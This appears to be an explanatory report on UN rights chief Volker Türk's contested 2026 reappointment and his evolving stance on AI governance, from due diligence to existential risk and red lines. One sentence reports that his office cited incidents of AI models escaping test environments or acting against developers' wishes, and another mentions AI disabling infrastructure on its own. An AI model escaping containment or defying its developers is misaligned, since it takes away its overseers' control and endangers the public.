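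Brunnstrom (2026) reported for Reuters, in *UN assembly approves mandate extension for rights chief, despite US warning*, that the EU fully backed Türk, as did African and many Latin American states, and that China also voted for him. Sudan, Syria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, all under active UN scrutiny, voted for him too. CIVICUS Lens' *A divided vote for the UN's human rights chief* took this as a sign that even heavily criticised governments may value a working relationship with the office.

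After the vote, Russia's deputy ambassador told Türk that 71 delegations was "exactly the mandate you have". That figure counts only the states that voted against Russia's alternative, and 144 states then voted for the full term. At least 73 of those 144 had not voted against the Russian text, which shows that support for Türk was broader than support for the way Guterres had handled the matter.

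### The US case and UN Watch's campaign

Jeff Bartos, who represents the United States on UN management and reform, said that someone had "quietly shoved" the vote onto the agenda at the last minute, months before Türk's term was due to expire. He called the nomination "classic UN cronyism", describing it as a deal by a departing Secretary-General to give an old friend four more years of salary.

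The complaint about timing was well founded, and states that had no objection to Türk himself shared it. Ecuador and Paraguay wanted more time. Peru, which abstained, worried about limiting the next Secretary-General's choices, and New Zealand described its own abstention as procedural. Roth, who wanted a tougher High Commissioner, called the process "a stealth procedure" in ABC News' *UN human rights chief faces opposition in vote to extend his term* (2026). Guterres's spokesman replied that he had followed the rules and consulted member states and regional groups. The UN had offered much the same defence in 2022, but that time it had advertised the post. The charge of cronyism is harder to assess, because Türk and Guterres had worked together for years but Bartos offered no evidence of a deal.

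Bartos called the office "nothing more than a political megaphone". According to *General Assembly*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, he accused Türk of lecturing democracies about border security while going easy on Cuba, and of staying silent for 12 days after Iran began killing protesters. Türk had called for investigations into deaths in US immigration custody, deplored US and Israeli use of force against Iran, and said that US air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific had reportedly killed more than 200 people.

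UN Watch, a Geneva group that monitors the UN, made several of the same points. Anadolu Ajansı's *BM Genel Kurulu, BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk'ün görev süresini* described the group as pro-Israel. UN Watch publicised the planned vote on 22 July and urged democracies to vote no. By its count, Türk had condemned Israel 58 times in two years but criticised Venezuela only four times, and had condemned the United States more often than China, North Korea, Cuba, Saudi Arabia and Qatar combined.

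These figures were out of date because they came from an earlier UN Watch report on statements Türk initiated between October 2022 and October 2024. They miss his criticism of China in June 2026 and his later condemnation of Iran for killing thousands of protesters. Of the 58 statements on Israel, 49 concerned the war with Hamas, and counting statements ignores how many people a conflict kills. UN Watch also told democracies that North Korea wanted Türk to have a second term, but North Korea co-sponsored the Russian text and then voted against him. UN Watch's finding that he had said nothing about Cuba, Eritrea or North Korea in two years is more damaging, if the count is complete, because his mandate covers everyone.

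UN Watch's best argument was about the incentives created by seeking a second term. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, High Commissioner until 2018, declined to seek one because it might involve "bending a knee in supplication". Hillel Neuer, UN Watch's director, asked why Türk was not saying the same. It is unclear from Türk's record whether he softened his criticism to win votes. He had criticised Russia, Israel and the United States severely enough to lose their votes, while China, which critics said he treated too gently, voted for him. He no longer has this incentive, since the rules allow only one renewal.

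### What was new about the second term

Türk is the first High Commissioner to receive a second full term of four years, and will be the first to serve two if he stays until October 2030. Opponents called the reappointment unprecedented, but Mary Robinson had received an extra year after her first term, and Navi Pillay an extra two. The US representative mentioned only one earlier reappointment, of two years, and so left out Robinson's. Türk's reappointment was also put to a contested vote, whereas the Assembly had approved earlier nominees by consensus.

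### Whether Washington carried out its threat

Before the final vote, Bartos warned that the United States would "immediately reassess our engagement, participation, and funding" if the Assembly approved Türk. Three days later, the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee argued that the United States should stop funding the office (Marquez, 2026, *Republicans Challenge UN Funding Over Support for Cuba and China*), though a committee majority cannot make that decision alone.

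The administration does not appear to have taken new action against the office since the vote. In September 2026 the State Department restated its reasons for leaving the Human Rights Council, but UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) noted that this decision dated from February 2025. CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* says the United States formally withdrew from the office itself. This probably confuses the office with the Council, since the office is part of the UN Secretariat and has no member states.

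The United States also had little funding left to cut. It had ended its voluntary contributions to the office in 2025 and halted most of its compulsory payments to the UN. By the time of the vote, it owed the UN nearly $4 billion, including peacekeeping costs.

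## How digital technology and AI entered his work

When Türk became High Commissioner, his office had already been working on digital technology for several years. The Human Rights Council had passed resolutions on privacy in the digital age since 2015 and on new and emerging technologies since 2019. One of these resolutions, passed in July 2021, asked the office to consult experts on how technology companies should apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The office had also been running the B-Tech project since 2019 to develop guidance on the same question.

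Türk also inherited a policy on AI from Bachelet. Digital Watch's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights calls for moratorium on AI systems* reported that she called on states to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and to suspend the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards existed. She also wanted them to stop using remote biometric recognition in public spaces (such as cameras that identify passers-by from their faces) until the authorities could show that it was accurate and lawful.

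### The Guiding Principles and an AI product

The Guiding Principles, which the Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, say that states must protect people from abuses by companies, that companies must respect human rights "wherever they operate and whatever their size or industry", and that victims should have access to a remedy. The Principles are legally binding on companies only where a state has written them into its law.

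Companies are supposed to meet their responsibility through human rights due diligence. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and has trained it on one employer's past decisions. It first has to find out whom the software could harm. If managers used to pass over women who had taken time out to raise children, the software may have learned to do the same, so the company should test it on applications like theirs and talk to the people affected. It then has to act on what it finds, perhaps by retraining the model or by refusing to sell it to employers who would reject people automatically. After the release, it compares rejection rates between groups, follows up complaints, and tells the public what it has found and done.

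How much each firm must do depends on its part in the harm. An employer that rejects a woman for a discriminatory reason causes the harm. A developer that knew about the bias and sold the software anyway contributes to the harm and should help remedy it, for instance by getting the employer to reconsider the applicants it rejected. A company that rents computers to the developer may only be linked to the harm, and should then use whatever influence it has. A firm that can't deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harms, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether anyone can undo them.

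According to Stanford University's *The Human Rights Dimensions of Generative AI*, B-Tech's main point about generative AI is that its harms violate internationally protected rights as well as damaging society in general. This gives the rejected applicant a definite ground for complaint. The weakness is that the company examines itself, and the Principles provide no inspector to check its work.

### Generative AI and the EU's AI Act

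In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Türk warned that recent advances in AI posed a grave threat to human rights, according to The Star's *UN says AI poses 'serious risk' for human rights* (2023). He called for safeguards but gave few details at that stage.

Türk (2023) went into detail that November in an open letter, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights highlights issues with AI Act*, written while the EU was negotiating the Act. He praised the EU's ambition but objected to several proposals. One would have let companies decide for themselves that their products were not "high-risk", the category on which the Act places its heaviest duties. Another would have exempted systems used for national security. He also wanted strict limits on biometric surveillance and on predicting which individuals will commit crimes, and he backed the European Parliament's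 plan for comprehensive assessments of each system's impact on fundamental rights.

He got some of what he asked for. The Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, banned crime predictions based solely on profiling and restricted live facial recognition by the police, with exceptions. It required impact assessments, though mainly from public bodies and firms providing public services. But it kept the national security exemption and a version of the opt-out, under which companies had to document their decision to opt out and could not opt out for systems that profile people. It is impossible to tell how much the letter contributed, since the Parliament and many NGOs were pressing for the same changes.

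On 30 November 2023, Türk opened a B-Tech summit on generative AI in Geneva, where companies, governments, investors and NGOs discussed new papers from the B-Tech project, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024). In a speech around this time, he called generative AI "a paradox of progress" and worried about disinformation in the elections due in 2024, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner Urges Global Collaboration for Human Rights-Centric Governance*.

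He took the argument to Silicon Valley in February 2024. On 14 February he gave a keynote at Stanford to about 50 students and faculty, according to The Stanford Daily's *U.N. High Commissioner for Human Rights cautions against AI* (2024). Google's head of human rights was on the panel that followed. Türk told Axios that companies didn't need to wait for new regulation, because they should already be complying with the Guiding Principles (*"Extremely concerned": UN official warns Silicon Valley execs of AI dangers*, 2024). This was a sensible argument for someone who cannot give companies orders, but it relied on their goodwill, and within two years he was asking governments for much more.

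### The Global Digital Compact

At the Summit of the Future in September 2024, states adopted the non-binding Global Digital Compact, which Guterres had proposed in *Our Common Agenda*. It covers internet access, the digital economy, online safety, data and AI. In it, states call on technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments throughout a technology's life. They also agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Governments, companies, academics and civil society met in Geneva for two days in July 2026 for the first dialogue (Kawamori, 2026, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*).

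Türk's office got less from the Compact than its supporters had hoped. Shortly before the summit, the United Kingdom said in a statement distributed by Publicnow (2024) that it wanted the Compact to strengthen the office's capacity to advise governments and others on human rights. The final text acknowledges the office's advisory service on digital technology but limits it to existing and voluntary resources, with no new budget. The office's funding fell shortly afterward.

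### Power, medicines and the duties of states

By late 2025 Türk was talking more about who controls the technology. In an AFP interview published in The Sun Daily as *UN rights chief warns of unregulated tech giants' power* (2025), he named the power of a small number of technology companies as his key concern. On 24 November he told the UN's forum on business and human rights that, without proper safeguards, AI systems could become "a modern-day Frankenstein's monster". According to AFP's report of the speech, which SpaceDaily published, he listed privacy, political participation, free expression and work as the rights under threat.

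He also announced a helpdesk on business and human rights and pointed to recent court rulings against companies in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia. UN News said the cases concerned companies' operations, supply chains and environmental practices. They show that courts will sometimes hold companies liable for abuses, but courts would find it much harder to trace an injury to the design of an AI model.

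In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Türk compared AI with medicines. He told Sharma (2026), in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*, that drug companies may have to test a product for a long time before selling it, so AI companies should carry out human rights impact assessments when they design, launch and market their products. The comparison supports a stronger demand than this, and Bachelet's moratorium was closer to how medicines are regulated. A drug company has to convince a regulator, which can keep the drug off the market, whereas a company doing an impact assessment may read the results and sell the product anyway.

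The report that his office published on 18 June 2026 dealt with the duties of states. It extended due diligence, which the Guiding Principles mostly assign to companies, to governments whenever they design, buy, sell or use AI. According to CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the report started from the standard duties to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. If a welfare agency buys software that flags claimants for fraud, respecting rights means not cutting off a family solely because the software flagged them. Protecting rights means regulating the company that made the software, and fulfilling them could mean ensuring people can appeal to someone with the power to restore their payments.

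The report treats this checking as continuous, from the choice of training data to remedies after something goes wrong. The CADE Project's summary, *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, describes procurement as a major gap because governments often buy AI under rules without strong human rights standards. Independent UN experts had made a similar point a year earlier, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. Procurement is a good place to start, since a government can refuse to buy a product without passing a new law. Where a government cannot effectively reduce a serious risk, the report advises it not to use the system or to prohibit it.

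### The speech of 7 September 2026

Three months later, Türk went much further when he opened the Human Rights Council's autumn session. He said that, like "industry insiders", he feared advanced AI could become "an existential risk to humanity". He asked for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety before it was too late and promised to write to AI companies.

He wanted the countries that host AI companies, and those in the supply chain, to agree on red lines, or things that AI may never do or be used for. He also asked companies to work together much more closely on security, and called for independent verification so that governments and the public would not have to take a company's word for what its models can do. He did not say where the red lines should be. He came closest in another part of the speech, where he joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement,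 after reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August.

He and his office supported the warning by citing recent incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments or acted against their developers' wishes.

Türk complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, but he did not name their companies. No company appears in the transcript, *HRC 63* (Türk, 2026), and Farge, who covered the speech for Reuters, wrote that he spoke "without naming any". According to some reports he did name them, and *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Reuters report gave its own list of top AI companies, made up of those three and Google, which readers could easily have mistaken for his.

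### The letter of 14 September

A week later he sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. He wrote that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). The letter was more specific than the speech. He asked the countries that host frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, to make the companies report serious incidents, to verify what their models can do, and to make human rights due diligence compulsory.

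Compulsory due diligence would fix the main weakness of the Guiding Principles if a regulator could reject poor assessments. Incident reporting is probably the easiest of the three to introduce, and the EU's AI Act already requires it from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Verification is harder because evaluators have not settled how to do it. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four open letters on AI governance from the second half of 2026 and found that three called for shared standards. The letters shared few signatories, which suggests that agreement on those standards is not close.

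Two days before Türk's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to "pace the frontier" by continuing to develop AI while taking the time to build adequate safeguards. His proposal included outside evaluation and more coordination between companies and between governments. Türk welcomed it but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", as Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reported.

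A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and any company can leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes expensive. A government can bind all the companies in its territory, but it then has to worry that they will lose customers to companies abroad. Türk therefore asked the United States and China, where he said the leading companies were, to align their rules so that neither would gain by having weaker ones.

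He was less convincing on the objection that safety rules slow innovation. He answered that nobody should have to give up their human rights for the sake of progress. That is a reason to accept slower innovation, but it doesn't show that the delay would do little harm. Türk himself thinks AI could help cure diseases and deal with the climate crisis, so on his view a delay could also harm people's health. He would have done better to argue that the rules are worth the delay.

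According to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026), Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Google's leadership publicly supported Amodei. They were responding to his essay, and their support does not extend to the binding rules that Türk wanted. In November Türk said again that he had written to the companies, but the AFP report of his remarks does not mention a reply.

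### What he meant by existential risk

Farge noted that Türk did not elaborate on the risk in his September speech. A spokesperson for his office said that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. People in the AI industry usually use "existential risk" to mean a risk that could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control over its future. The spokesperson's examples would be terrible, but they fall well short of that, since countries have recovered from long blackouts and from coups.

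Governments can prepare for a power grid failure with backup systems and repair the grid afterwards, but nobody could repair anything after human extinction. If extinction is a real possibility, there is a much stronger case for stopping some kinds of AI development altogether.

Türk's earlier work offers a way to address the danger of extinction through AI, though he has not spelled it out. The Guiding Principles put irreversible harm near the top of a company's priorities. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that states must protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. It is hard to show that extinction through AI meets this standard of foreseeability.

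Türk relied on "industry insiders" for this without saying which ones. The most obvious candidates are the 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help "buy time to address emerging risks", as Pielemeier recounts. Governments should take their concern seriously, because they know the technology and many would presumably lose money if development slowed. But governments cannot learn from that concern how likely a catastrophe is, or which red lines would prevent one.

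In 2023 and 2024 Türk mostly discussed particular rights, such as privacy. Even when he returned to Frankenstein's monster in New Delhi, his example of a technology out of control was the hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar, which people had written and social media had spread. By September 2026 his emphasis had clearly shifted to the danger that an AI system's own behaviour could pose to everyone.

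He kept his earlier concerns. The September speech also covered AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment, and the letter argued that governments should judge AI primarily by its impact on human rights. He also still called for due diligence. But due diligence partly relies on noticing harm and compensating people for it, as with the rejected job applicants, and this is impossible after a disaster that nobody survives. Red lines and independent verification can work before the harm happens, so it makes sense that he added them when he started to talk about existential risk.

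### "Medieval" control and the US position

On 19 November 2026, at the RightsX summit in Geneva, Türk described AI as "governed in an almost mediaeval way", by a select few with virtually no checks or accountability. Kitson (2026), in *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*, reported that Türk based this on five technology companies owning more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The figure supports his point about concentration, but his claim that there are virtually no checks goes too far, since he had welcomed South Korea's steps on AI governance in September. His narrower claim, that no common rules exist to pace or steer AI development, is much easier to defend.

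He was also a little clearer about the danger, saying the day might not be far off when AI could cut off the critical infrastructure of entire countries, "either on its own or in the wrong hands". This at least distinguished a system that escapes control from one that people misuse. The risk he described was still to infrastructure, but he also asked who gets to decide what chances to take when people discuss the odds of civilisational collapse. That question is valid whatever the odds are, because people outside the companies bear the risk and have had almost no say in it.

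Türk pointed out that even a bottle of milk has to go through layers of testing and regulation before it reaches a shop. He also suggested giving AI the Universal Declaration of Human Rights "as the task" in training. Anthropic had already tried something similar in 2023, when it included principles drawn from the Declaration among those it used to train its Claude models. The Declaration is a reasonable source of values, but it gives little guidance when two rights conflict, such as one person's free expression and another's privacy.

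The larger obstacle to his demands is the US government, which had also voted against his second term. On 14 September, the day of Türk's letter, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he had softened somewhat, telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November, the day Türk spoke of medieval government, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

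Reporting rules and compulsory due diligence are robust regulation in any normal sense. Other governments can impose them on American companies that sell in their markets, as the EU has begun to do. But those governments cannot easily inspect a model that a company is still developing in the United States, and if Türk is right about the existential risk, some of the danger arises before a model goes on sale.
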